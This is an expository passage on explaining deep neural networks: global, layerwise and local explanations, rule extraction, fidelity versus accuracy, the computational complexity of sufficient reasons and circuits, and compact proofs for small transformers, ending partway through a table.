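# Global, Layerwise and Local Explanations of Deep Networks, and How Their Fidelity Is Measured

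## What global, local and layerwise explanations are, and what fidelity measures

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of input numbers into an output, such as a class label, through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each value from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products and applies an activation function to the sum. In the simplest case, the activation function outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 if it does not. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a deep network has several of them. A training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs come close to the known answers in a set of examples. The trained network may classify new cases very well, but a reader cannot tell from its weights, which can number in the billions, why it puts a case in one class and not another.

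An explanation of a network describes how its outputs depend on its inputs, simply enough for a person to follow. One long line of work writes these descriptions as if-then rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers of this kind. It dates the first method to 1988 and reports that research was busy in the 1990s, then declined, and has revived in recent years as the interpretability of neural networks again became an important research topic.

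A global explanation covers the whole network, a layerwise explanation covers it one layer at a time, and a local explanation covers a single decision. Any of them can look convincing and still be wrong about the network, so researchers need to measure fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches the network. Many papers call this faithfulness.

### Three explanations of one small network

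A toy network approves or rejects loans using three yes-or-no facts about an applicant: a steady income, savings, and a past missed payment. It has two hidden units. Unit H1 adds income and savings and switches on if the sum is at least 1. Unit H2 subtracts the missed payment from savings and switches on if the result is at least 0. The output unit approves the loan if both hidden units are on. With three facts there are eight possible applicants.

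| Income | Savings | Missed payment | H1 | H2 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

A global explanation is a description meant to hold for every input the network may receive. Here, it would be that the network approves anyone who has savings, or who has both a steady income and no missed payment. This description matches all eight rows and does not mention the hidden units.

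A layerwise explanation describes each layer's units in terms of the layer before, for every input. Unit H1 is on when at least one of the income and savings conditions holds. Unit H2 is on when at least one of the savings and clean payment record conditions holds. The output is "approve" when both H1 and H2 are on. All three rules are M-of-N rules, which are satisfied when at least M of their N conditions hold.

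A local explanation accounts for the output on one input, or on inputs close to it. For the applicant with an income, no savings and no missed payment, a local explanation might be that the network approved the loan because of the income and the clean record together, since it would have refused if either had been missing. This explanation is correct for this applicant but would be false for one with savings, because neither fact would then affect the output.

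The meanings of "global" and "local" have changed. In *Extracting comprehensible models from trained neural networks*, an earlier survey listed by El Mekkaoui and colleagues, "global" methods treated the network as a black box and "local" methods worked through it unit by unit. Current authors mostly use the words for the scope of the explanation, as Yang, Du and Hu (2019) do in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*.

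### Surrogates and their fidelity

An exact global explanation of the loan network fits in one sentence. But a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2^100 possible input combinations, more than 10^30, and an exact set of rules for it may be no easier to read than the weights. Most explanations of larger networks are therefore surrogates, which are simpler models, such as a set of rules, a decision tree or a linear formula, that stand in for the network. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026), a review of 273 studies, sets three conditions for extracting a symbolic surrogate. The procedure must leave the network unchanged, the surrogate's predictions must approximate the network's on a target distribution of inputs, and the surrogate must have an explicit meaning that a person can read.

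Fidelity puts a number on the approximation. For a network N, a surrogate R and a set of test inputs I,

fidelity of R = (number of inputs x in I with R(x) = N(x)) / (number of inputs in I).

Suppose someone explains the loan network by the rule "approve if the applicant has savings". The rule agrees with the network on seven of the eight rows, so its fidelity is 87.5%. It disagrees only for applicants who have an income, a clean record and no savings. If 40 of a bank's 100 actual applicants fit that description, the rule's fidelity over those 100 people is 60%. A fidelity figure therefore has a definite meaning only when the set of inputs is specified.

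The definition of fidelity also applies to single layers. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) compare a rule for a hidden unit with that unit's state in the network. They average |R(x) − N(x)| over the test inputs, where R(x) is the rule's output and N(x) is the unit's state. Both are 0 or 1, so this error is one minus the fidelity. They call this a soundness measure, although soundness in the stricter sense requires a proof that everything the rules state about the network is true.

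Some models, such as a short decision tree that makes the predictions itself, need no such test because the model is its own explanation. Yang and colleagues therefore credit these models with full fidelity, but they don't do the same for surrogates, which usually work differently from the system they approximate.

### Fidelity is not accuracy

Accuracy is how often a model or a surrogate matches the true labels, which in the loan example record whether borrowers repaid. A surrogate's accuracy only loosely constrains its fidelity, or how often it agrees with the network. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 inputs into two classes and gets 900 right, while a rule set gets 880 right. The network makes 100 errors and the rules make 120. If they share no errors, they disagree on 220 inputs and agree on 780, so fidelity is 78%. If the rules repeat all the network's errors and add 20 of their own,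 they disagree on only 20 inputs, and fidelity is 98%. With the same two accuracies, fidelity can fall anywhere in this range, depending on how many errors the network and the rules share.

In general, if the network errs on a share a of the inputs, the surrogate on a share b, and both err together on a share s, then for two classes

fidelity = 1 − (a + b − 2s).

Accuracy determines a and b, but finding s requires comparing the two models' outputs directly. Fidelity does limit how much the models' accuracies can differ. If they disagree on 2% of inputs, their accuracies differ by at most two percentage points. *NN2Rules* (2022) presents an algorithm that turns a network into a complete list of rules with 100% fidelity, so the list has the same test accuracy as the network. A shorter list, built from a subset of the rules, has slightly lower fidelity and accuracy.

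The right measure of a set of extracted rules depends on what the rules are for. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* adopts the computer scientist Zhou's category of rule extraction *using* neural networks, where the network is only a step toward a readable model that will replace it. Accuracy is the right test for that purpose, and researchers have found rule sets that do better on unseen cases than the networks they came from. If the rules are meant to explain the network, this improvement is a defect. Wherever the rules correct one of the network's mistakes, they misdescribe the network, and someone using them to audit it would miss that mistake.

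Users' approval of an explanation does not show that it has high fidelity. Yang and colleagues treat an explanation's usefulness to its audience as a separate property, persuasibility, and warn that explanations people prefer may not fully represent how the system works.

### Extraction from inside the network and from outside

There are two main ways to obtain a surrogate. One is decompositional extraction, which derives rules from the network's units, layers and weights, and so produces a layerwise explanation before a global one. In the loan network, H1 has equal positive weights on income and savings and a threshold of 1, so either condition alone switches it on. H2 has a positive weight on savings, an equal negative weight on the missed payment and a threshold of 0, so either savings or a clean record switches it on. Substituting both rules into the rule for the output gives "(income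 or savings) and (savings or no missed payment)", which simplifies to the global explanation above.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that decompositional methods assume that units take discrete values after training, whereas most units in practice output a continuous range of values. Odense and d'Avila Garcez point out that rules chained through many hidden layers quickly become too complex to read unless each rule is extremely simple.

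Pedagogical extraction uses only the network's inputs and outputs. According to Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, Craven and Shavlik introduced the approach in 1994 and Andrews and colleagues gave it its name a year later. The idea is to treat extraction as a learning problem in which the network plays the teacher. (Andrews and colleagues named a mixed category as well, the eclectic methods, which draw on the network's internals to help a learner of this sort.)

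*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, describes the best-known early example, TREPAN, which grows a decision tree from a network's answers. The algorithm first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's own classifications. It then expands the tree one node at a time, starting where it expects the largest gain in fidelity. It estimates this gain as the share of inputs that reach the node times the share of those on which the tree disagrees with the network. Choosing a split requires at least 1,000 examples. If too few training examples reach the node, TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to it and runs the network on them. Each split is an M-of-N condition, and in the experiments the tree stopped growing at 15 internal nodes. TREPAN only queries the network, so it works on any classifier.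 However, it draws each feature of the generated inputs separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur in practice and shape the tree to fit them.

Craven and Shavlik reported both accuracy and fidelity, and their results show that the two can differ in practice. On a heart-disease data set, the network was right on 84.5% of test cases and the tree on 81.8%. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the network was right on 90.6% and the tree on 87.6%. The tree was about three points less accurate than the network on both tasks, but the two agreed on 94.1% of the heart cases and only 85.7% of the promoter cases. If both tasks are two-class, the formula above implies that the heart tree repeated nearly all of the network's errors, while the promoter tree repeated fewer than half. Craven and Shavlik call the trees close approximations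 to their networks, which is a generous description of the promoter tree.

### The argument for measuring fidelity

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, a survey whose journal version is Garcez and Lamb (2023), argue that the field later dropped this habit at a cost. Their reasoning starts from the early work on extraction, which, they write, always judged its results by fidelity. A simple model can only count as an explanation of a complex one if the two agree to a high degree. Many recent methods no longer check this, and an explanation that appears excellent may then be simply wrong, in the sense that it is not an explanation of the model in question at all. They single out LIME, a popular method that fits a simple formula around one input, as capable of very low fidelity. A proof of soundness would be better still, but they expect its computational cost to grow exponentially,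 which in practice may leave a measured fidelity as the only check available.

The core of this is hard to dispute, and others had reached it independently of any preference for rules. Ras and colleagues call fidelity "arguably the most important property" of an explanation method. The historical claim needs some qualification. Andrews and colleagues listed fidelity among the quality criteria in their 1995 classification of extraction methods, so it was at least an established norm, but researchers on local explanations did not all stop testing. Yang and colleagues describe a common check in which the tester alters the input features that an explanation marks as important and records how much the output changes. This check is meant to test fidelity but doesn't produce an agreement rate, so its results can't be compared directly with the older figures. Stan and colleagues found that evaluation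 methods were still uneven across their 273 studies, and in 2026 they still had to recommend that authors report faithfulness alongside accuracy.

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb also concede a limit on their own side. A very large set of rules is no easier to grasp as a whole than a large network, although it does supply a traceable chain of reasons for each individual case. Where no compact description exists, they accept that local explanations may have to do. Five years later d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, went further. In this article of December 2025 he calls extraction from networks the size of large language models a daunting task, "if not impossible", and gives their sheer scale as the reason. He proposes to extract rules from small parts of a network while it is still in training, reason with what the rules contain, and then train further. Fidelity remains his standard metric,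 now applied to the parts.

Three questions about global, layerwise and local explanations remain, and only worked cases can answer them. The first is what makes global explanation hard. The obstacle could be the computation needed to find the rules, the length of the rules, or the fidelity lost in shortening them. The second is what a local explanation misses. Ras and colleagues hold that rules for one input or its neighbourhood are more faithful than rules for all inputs, which is hard to reconcile with what d'Avila Garcez and Lamb report about LIME. The third is what a high fidelity score shows. Suppose a second loan network had one hidden unit that detects savings, another that detects an income with a clean record, and an output that approves if either is on. It would give the same answer as the original network on all eight applicants, and the one-sentence global explanation would score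 100% on both, though their hidden units compute different things.

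## How hard global and local explanations are to compute

An exact global explanation of a network can be infeasible for three separate reasons. The description may be too long to write down. It may be short, but confirming it requires showing that it is correct on every input. Or finding the shortest description may require searching through many candidates. Local explanations can run into the same problems.

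Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so it can measure these obstacles. Its application to rule extraction goes back at least to Golea's 1996 technical report, *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, but most of the results below date from 2020 or later.

### The length of an exact description

A parity function takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A small network of threshold units can compute it with n hidden units, where hidden unit k switches on when at least k inputs are 1. If s inputs are 1, hidden units 1 to s are on and the rest are off. The output unit has a threshold of 1 and adds up the hidden units with alternating weights of +1 and −1, which gives 1 if s is odd and 0 if s is even. For 20 inputs, the network has 420 weights and 21 thresholds.

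An "or of ands" description of the same function is a list of conjunctions, such as "x1 is 1 and x2 is 0 and x3 is 0". The output is 1 if at least one of them holds. For parity, each conjunction must mention all n inputs. If it left one out, flipping that input would change the parity while the conjunction still held, so the conjunction would be wrong for one of the input's two values. A conjunction that mentions every input fits exactly one combination of values. Half of the 2^n combinations contain an odd number of 1s, so the description needs 2^(n−1) conjunctions, which is 524,288 for n = 20. A faster algorithm would not help, because the description itself is that long.

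The length depends on the rule language, though. A decision tree for 20-input parity needs more than a million leaves, because every path must test every input. A decision diagram, which is like a tree but allows branches to merge, needs only 39 test nodes, because it only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

M-of-N rules also work well here. The rule for hidden unit k is "at least k of the 20 inputs are 1". The rule for the output unit is "at least 11 of these 20 conditions hold", where the conditions are "H1 on, H2 off, H3 on, H4 off" and so on. If the conditions are grouped in consecutive pairs, exactly one condition holds in any pair whose units are both on or both off. Both hold if the first unit is on and the second is off. Because the hidden units switch on in order, this happens in one pair if s is odd and in none if s is even, so 11 conditions hold for odd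 s and 10 for even s. A layerwise explanation of 21 rules therefore describes the network without error, although a reader might not notice that together the rules mean "odd".

Networks can compactly compute many functions besides parity. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, prove that an algorithm can quickly turn any logic circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates into an equivalent network. A network can therefore compactly compute any function that a circuit can compute compactly, even if the function's rules in some chosen language are enormous.

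### Complexity classes in plain words

Complexity theory groups problems by how fast the worst-case work grows with the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube. Running a network on one input is easy in this sense.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. "Does this network approve any applicant at all?" is in NP because one approved applicant proves a "yes", and a single run of the network confirms it. Finding that applicant may take far longer. coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a proof. "Does this network approve everyone?" is in coNP because one refused applicant proves a "no". A "yes" may have no proof much shorter than going through every possible applicant, which is the checking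 obstacle described above.

The second level of the hierarchy contains the classes Σ2P and Π2P. A typical Σ2P problem is to decide whether some choice works in every case, for example whether there are three facts about an applicant that settle the decision whatever the other facts are. Checking any one set of three facts is itself a coNP problem. A typical Π2P problem is to decide whether every choice leaves some case that works. A separate class, #P (pronounced "sharp P"), contains counting problems, such as how many of the possible applicants the network approves.

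A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP contain problems outside P, that the second level is harder still, and that exact counting is harder than both. The hardness results in this section all depend on unproven assumptions like these.

### Sufficient reasons for one input and for all inputs

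Complexity results need an exact definition of an explanation. The most studied one is the sufficient reason, a set of input features that, once fixed, settles the prediction whatever the others are. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define a local and a global version. Let f be the network's function, x an input and S a set of features. Write (x_S; z) for the input that takes its values from x on the features in S and from another input z everywhere else. Then

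S is a local sufficient reason for x if f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z,

S is a global sufficient reason for f if f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every x and every z.

In the loan network described earlier, let x1 stand for savings, x2 for a steady income, x3 for a clean payment record, and x4 for a fact the network ignores, such as whether the application came by post. The network computes f = x1 or (x2 and x3). If all four are true for an applicant, the input is (1,1,1,1). Savings alone guarantee approval, so {1} is a local sufficient reason. Income and a clean record together also guarantee it, so {2,3} is another. Both are minimal, meaning that neither stays sufficient if a feature is removed. The only minimal global sufficient reason is {1,2,3}, because each of these three facts changes the decision for some applicant and the fourth never does.

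Bassan and colleagues also call a feature necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason, and redundant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason. For the applicant above, no feature is necessary, since {1} and {2,3} have no feature in common, and only x4 is redundant. They also relax sufficiency by asking what share of the possible values for the other features leaves the output unchanged when some features are fixed. Fixing only the applicant's income preserves the approval in 75% of cases.

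The table gives their results for multilayer networks, in which each hidden unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Barceló and colleagues had already established the local results for sufficient reasons and for counting.

| Question about a multilayer network | For one input (local) | For all inputs (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
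| Is there a sufficient reason of at most k features? | Σ2P-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature necessary? | in P | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | Π2P-complete | coNP-complete |
| What share of completions keeps the output? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Checking a given set is equally hard in both columns because a single counterexample is enough to refute it, but no short proof is known that would confirm it. Local necessity is easy to check because a feature is necessary for an input exactly when flipping that feature alone changes the output, so we only need to run the network twice. Global necessity requires the flip to change the output for every input. No feature in the loan network meets this requirement, while every feature in the parity network does.

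### Why the smallest local reason is harder to find than the global one

The result in the second row of the table is surprising because a statement about all inputs sounds harder to establish than a statement about one. It holds because a network has only one minimal global sufficient reason, leaving aside networks that always give the same output. Suppose two sets A and B are both global sufficient reasons. The output then never depends on features outside A or on features outside B. Changing every feature that is missing from at least one of the sets therefore has no effect, so the features that A and B share are also a global sufficient reason. Repeating this step leads to a single smallest set, which contains exactly the features that can change the output for some input. An algorithm therefore doesn't have to search over sets of features. It can check separately whether each feature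 ever changes the output, which takes n checks for n features.

A single input can have a vast number of minimal local reasons. Consider the rule "approve if at least 10 of 20 conditions hold" and an applicant who satisfies all 20. Any 10 of the conditions guarantee approval and no 9 do, so there are 184,756 minimal reasons. Bassan and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number grows in proportion to 2^n/√n, where n is the number of input features. The reasons in this example are all the same size, but in general some are shorter than others. Finding the shortest may require checking a great many candidates, and each check is a coNP problem.

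Local and global reasons are still closely related. Bassan and colleagues call a set of features a contrastive reason for an input if changing those features can change the output. They prove that a global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every input. An applicant with only savings has {1} as a contrastive reason. An applicant with an income and a clean record but no savings has two contrastive reasons, {2} and {3}. The smallest set that shares a feature with all three is {1,2,3}, the global reason found above.

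The gap between local and global explanations also depends on asking for the shortest local reason. One can find a minimal reason by starting with all n features and trying to drop each in turn, keeping those whose loss would allow the output to change. This takes n checks, the same as in the global case, but the result depends on the order. For the applicant with all four facts in their favour, trying to drop savings first leads to {2,3}, and trying to drop it last leads to {1}. Both are true explanations of the approval, and for many practical purposes either will do.

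Whether local or global explanations are harder to compute also depends on the kind of model. For a decision tree, as for networks, the local version is harder: finding a smallest local reason is NP-complete, while the global version is in P. The order reverses for a linear model, which compares a single weighted sum with a threshold. Each feature's value and weight give its exact contribution to one decision, so an algorithm can rank the features by contribution and take them from the top. The same ranking helps in extracting rules from single units. The global question is coNP-complete even for these models, because a feature with a nonzero weight may never change the result. For example, if three features have weight 5, a fourth has weight 1 and the threshold is 10, the first three can only add up to 0, 5, 10 or 15, so the fourth never matters. With a hundred arbitrary weights, deciding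 whether a feature ever matters means deciding whether some combination of the others lands just below the threshold, which is a version of subset sum, a classic hard problem.

Linear models are often recommended as the readable alternative to neural networks, so it is surprising that they are hard to explain globally. Bassan and colleagues think the result supports an earlier view that a linear model's weights explain its individual decisions better than its overall behaviour. The result could equally count against using the smallest global reason as a test of readability. Anyone can read four weights and a threshold, and the hard problem is the rather specialised one of finding which inputs could be deleted without any effect.

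### Reasons that hold most of the time

A strict sufficient reason allows no exceptions, so it tends to be long. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) study a looser version, in which the output must stay the same with probability at least δ when the remaining features vary at random. The global version averages this probability over all inputs. Setting δ to 1 gives the strict definitions.

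Loosening the definition changes which explanations are easy to find. Take an applicant with savings, no income and a missed payment, and suppose a coin toss decides each fact we don't fix. If we fix nothing, the network approves with probability 62.5%. If we fix only the lack of income, the probability falls to 50%, so adding a true fact about the applicant can make an explanation worse. As a result, a procedure that removes features one at a time can stop at a set where no single feature can be removed, even though removing several at once would work.

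Such drops disappear in the global average. Over all applicants, fixing the income raises the chance of an unchanged decision from 53.1% to 56.3%, and Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing another feature can never lower the global value, whatever the model or the distribution of inputs. Removing features one at a time therefore always ends at a minimal global reason. The remaining difficulty is computing the average, which may run over astronomically many inputs. If the distribution comes from a fixed dataset, the average is quick to compute, and the whole procedure takes polynomial time for any model that itself runs quickly, including neural networks. Finding a minimal local reason in the same setting is still NP-hard for neural networks.

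The smallest global reason is also easier to approximate than the smallest local one. If the features are independent, a simple algorithm finds a global contrastive reason that is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For local reasons, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P equals NP, even with a dataset of one example.

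These are strong theorems, but they gain efficiency partly by changing what "global" covers. The polynomial-time result applies to the distribution that a dataset defines, not to every possible input, so the reason can omit a feature that matters only for kinds of input missing from the dataset, and the omission can go unnoticed. The strict case has a single minimal global reason, but for δ below 1 a network can have exponentially many. The procedure returns one of these, which is not better than the others just because it was returned.

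### What a global reason leaves out

None of this makes a whole network easy to describe, because a sufficient reason lists features without giving the rule that connects them to the output. The global reason for the loan network is {savings, income, clean record}. The same list would be correct for a network that approves only applicants with all three, or for one that approves anyone with an odd number of them. There are 256 ways to assign a yes-or-no output to every combination of three yes-or-no facts, and 218 of them depend on all three facts. The list rules out the other 38 but can't be used to distinguish among the 218.

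For 20-input parity, the global reason is all 20 inputs, which is a short and correct answer, while the "or of ands" description of the same network still needs 524,288 conjunctions. Bassan and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of the strict global definition. It requires that any feature left out of the list never matter, so the list often includes nearly every feature. For an image classifier, where almost any pixel can change the label of some borderline image, the list would probably include every pixel.

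A local reason is more informative about its one case. "This applicant has savings" fully explains the approval, and it is also a small rule, since the network approves everyone else with savings. Collecting such rules for enough applicants would produce an exact description of the network, but this can take a very large number of rules, as in the parity example.

### Circuits inside the network

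Explanations can also point to parts of the network, and here the order of difficulty reverses again, with global explanations harder to compute than local ones. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and the connections between them that researchers hypothesise is responsible for some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when the other units are removed. They prove that finding a sufficient circuit of limited size is NP-complete for one given input and Σ2P-complete for all inputs.

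The reversal occurs because "local" requires different things for the two kinds of explanation. Testing a circuit on one input takes one run of the circuit and a comparison of outputs, whereas testing a sufficient reason for one input requires considering every possible value of the remaining features, so even the local version contains a "for every" condition. A global circuit has to match the network on every input, which adds that condition to a search over circuits, and no uniqueness theorem simplifies that search as one does for global sufficient reasons. Whether global explanations are harder to compute than local ones therefore depends on the model and the kind of explanation.

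Finding small circuits remains hard even in shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximate solution. They do identify a useful weaker kind of circuit, called quasi-minimal, that an efficient algorithm can always find for a given input. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one unit whose removal breaks the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that one automated search method, which goes through the components one at a time and deletes each one whose removal changes the behaviour little, sometimes gives interesting results partly because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

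A toy case in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how weak that guarantee is. Six components feed an output that computes their parity. The first passes on the input x2, and the other five cancel one another out, so the network returns x2. The first five components form a quasi-minimal circuit because removing the first one breaks it, but the first alone would have been enough.

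Adolfi and colleagues also use the gap between local and global circuits to explain why some circuits look faithful in tests on a dataset but fail on other inputs. This is plausible, since efficient methods can check a circuit on a list of inputs much more easily than on all inputs. The explanation is only partial, as they acknowledge. A circuit may also fail outside the dataset simply because nobody looked for one that works there.

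### What worst-case results leave open about trained networks

A hardness theorem means that no efficient algorithm works for every network, provided the usual beliefs about complexity classes are right. A particular network may still be easy to explain. The proofs turn a problem already known to be hard into a question about a network. Barceló and colleagues, for example, start from a graph problem to prove that finding the fewest input changes that would alter a network's output is NP-complete. Training on loan records or photographs may never produce a network like the ones in these proofs, and trained networks may have regularities that make these questions easier.

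Limiting a network's depth does not, in general, make explanations easy to compute. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small local sufficient reason is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. In a finer analysis, Barceló and colleagues find that depth has some effect, with 36-layer networks strictly harder to explain than 6-layer ones. The result applies only to networks whose weights have few digits, and it depends on a further unproved assumption. Barceló and colleagues also caution that their measure of difficulty is a stand-in for interpretability, which most definitions tie to human understanding.

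Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because search methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a search method can fail on a problem that a better method would solve. Hadad and colleagues provide a clear example. They searched for circuits in small image classifiers using two methods. One tested each candidate circuit on sampled inputs. The other used a verifier, a program that proves properties of a network over a continuous region, to show that the circuit's output stayed close to the network's for every input in a small neighbourhood of the given ones.

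On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the sampling method took 0.23 seconds on average, but only 46.5% of its circuits stayed close to the network throughout the neighbourhood. The verified method took about 50 minutes (2,971 seconds), and all its circuits stayed close. They were only slightly larger, with about 19 components compared with 16. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 19.2% of the sampled circuits stayed close, and the verified search took about ten minutes. Since the verified method could find good circuits in these networks, the poor results of sampling were not due to the problem being intractable.

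On CIFAR-10, the proof made the search nearly 13,000 times slower, even though the networks were tiny by current standards and the proof covered only small neighbourhoods. Hadad and colleagues say that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models but are improving quickly. It is not yet known whether large trained networks are closer to the constructions in the hardness proofs or to these small classifiers.

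The theorems about exact descriptions don't rule out approximate ones, and a surrogate's fidelity is easy to estimate by sampling, however large the network is. With 10,000 independently drawn test inputs, the estimate will be within about one percentage point of the true value 95% of the time. This small absolute error is enough to distinguish a fidelity of 98% from one of 90%. It is consistent with the result that exact counting is #P-complete, and with the proof by Barceló and colleagues that counts for multilayer networks can't be efficiently approximated to within a small relative error. But if a surrogate and a network disagree on one input in a billion, 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss the disagreement, and ruling it out requires solving the coNP problem of whether the two agree on every input.

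## Explanations guaranteed to match the network, and what the guarantee costs

Sampling can miss rare inputs on which an explanation and the network disagree, and only a proof can rule out such disagreements. Researchers have attempted these proofs for if-then rules since the 1990s and, more recently, for small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

### Soundness and completeness

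A set of extracted rules is sound if every rule in it is true of the network, and complete if everything the network does follows from the set. In the loan network, the rule "approve if the applicant has savings" is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't cover the approved applicant who has an income and a clean record but no savings. Adding "approve if the applicant has an income and a clean record" makes the set complete. Rules that are both sound and complete have a fidelity of 100% on any set of inputs, so their fidelity doesn't need to be estimated from a sample.

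Soundness alone guarantees much less. The rule "Approve if the applicant has savings, an income and a clean record" is also sound, but if we count everyone it doesn't cover as refused, it agrees with the network on only four of the eight applicants. An empty set of rules is sound too. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb write that a sound method "will provably converge" to high fidelity, but this is true only if the method keeps adding rules until they cover almost every input.

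### Pruning the search with an ordering

Running the network on every possible input would give sound and complete rules but is rarely feasible. Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, reduce the number of runs by putting the input vectors in a partial order, in which some pairs are not ranked relative to each other.

In the loan network, all three facts favour the applicant if we record a clean payment history instead of a missed payment. One applicant then ranks above another if they have all the same favourable facts and at least one more. Since no favourable fact counts against an applicant in this network, an approval also holds for everyone ranked above that applicant, and a refusal holds for everyone below. The network approves an applicant with only savings, which settles all four cases with savings. It refuses an applicant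 with only an income and one with only a clean record, so it also refuses an applicant with none of the three. It approves an applicant with an income and a clean record but no savings. These four runs settle all eight cases. The two approvals with no approved applicant ranked below them, savings alone and an income with a clean record, give the two rules above.

Roughly speaking, a network is regular if each input pushes the output in only one direction, as here. Garcez and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound and complete for regular networks. The algorithm also applies simplification rules to shorten the result. For example, "approve if the applicant has savings and an income" is redundant given the rule about savings alone.

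The ordering doesn't remove the exponential worst case. Consider a network that approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions. It is regular, but a search that only queries the network has to test every combination of exactly 10 conditions and every combination of exactly 9, because their results can't be inferred from any others. That takes 352,716 runs out of a possible 1,048,576, and the number roughly doubles with each added condition. A single M-of-N rule describes this network, but the search can confirm it only by ruling out every exception. Odense (2019) notes in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* that the number of candidate rules is generally exponential too.

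### Splitting networks that have no such ordering

Many networks aren't regular. Suppose a network approves applicants for whom exactly one of two facts holds. Each fact helps some applicants and harms others, so an approved applicant would be rejected if the other fact also became true. The network could compute this with one hidden unit that switches on when at least one fact holds, another that switches on when both hold, and an output that subtracts the second from the first. Each of these units is regular on its own.

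Garcez and colleagues prove that every non-regular network contains regular subnetworks. Their algorithm is decompositional: it extracts rules from each subnetwork and combines them. The combined rules are sound, but in an earlier report on the same method, D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998) acknowledge that they had to give up completeness.

Combining rules can lose some that are true of the network. Hidden units usually output a range of values, so suppose a unit counts as "on" when its output is at least 0.6, and the output unit approves when the outputs of two hidden units add up to at least 1.5. In practice, both units might always output at least 0.9 when on, so the network would approve whenever both are on. But a proof that uses only the fact that both are on must allow for a sum as low as 1.2, so it can't establish that rule.

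Thrun developed another early method, validity interval analysis, which passes rule-like constraints through a network as ranges of values. If the output range lies entirely on one side of the decision threshold, this proves the rule. But ranges can lose information. For example, if two units copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a proof that treats their ranges separately can only show that the difference lies between −1 and 1.

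Garcez and colleagues still tested their system on traditional examples and real-world problems, and report very high fidelity. Without completeness, the soundness proof does not show how much of the network's behaviour the rules cover, so this has to be measured.

### Compact proofs for small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) try to prove how often a network is right, using an explanation of its internals to shorten the proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned.

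The main experiment uses 151 transformers trained from different random seeds. Each receives four tokens, which are whole numbers from 0 to 63, and must output the largest. Each network has one layer and, judging by the stated dimensions, about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy over all 16,777,216 possible sequences is 99.92%.

In this explanation, the network's attention mechanism, which sets how much each token contributes to the output, gives more weight to larger numbers, and raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The network then copies the number that received the most attention.

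A proof consists of a program that computes a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is at most the network's true accuracy. Researchers use the explanation to decide which calculations the program can skip or simplify. Where the explanation is incomplete, the program assumes the values that would lower accuracy the most, so a wrong explanation makes the bound low but still valid. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to assess mechanistic explanations obtained by any other method.

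The theorem is about the network's accuracy, which on this task equals the fidelity of the global explanation "the network outputs the largest token", because the correct answer is always the largest token.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, a "cubic" proof whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, and 100 variants that need less computation. They measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

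| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
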